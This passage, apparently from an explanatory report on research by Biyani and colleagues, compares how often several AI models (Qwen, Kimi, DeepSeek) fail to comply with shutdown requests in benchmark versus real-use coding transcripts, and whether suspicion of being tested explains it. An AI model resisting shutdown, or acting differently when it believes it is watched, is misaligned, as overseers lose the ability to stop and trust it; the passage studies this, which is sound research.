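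Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark recordings scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown request appeared. The SWE-chat recordings scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, about the same as genuine transcripts from ordinary use. If suspicion of being tested were the main influence on compliance, all the models' compliance should have changed in the same direction between the two kinds of recording. Instead, Qwen and Kimi failed more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, and DeepSeek failed less often. The comparison is rough because the SWE-chat trials also used different software and scoring rules, and because the tested models may recognize an evaluation that the judges miss.
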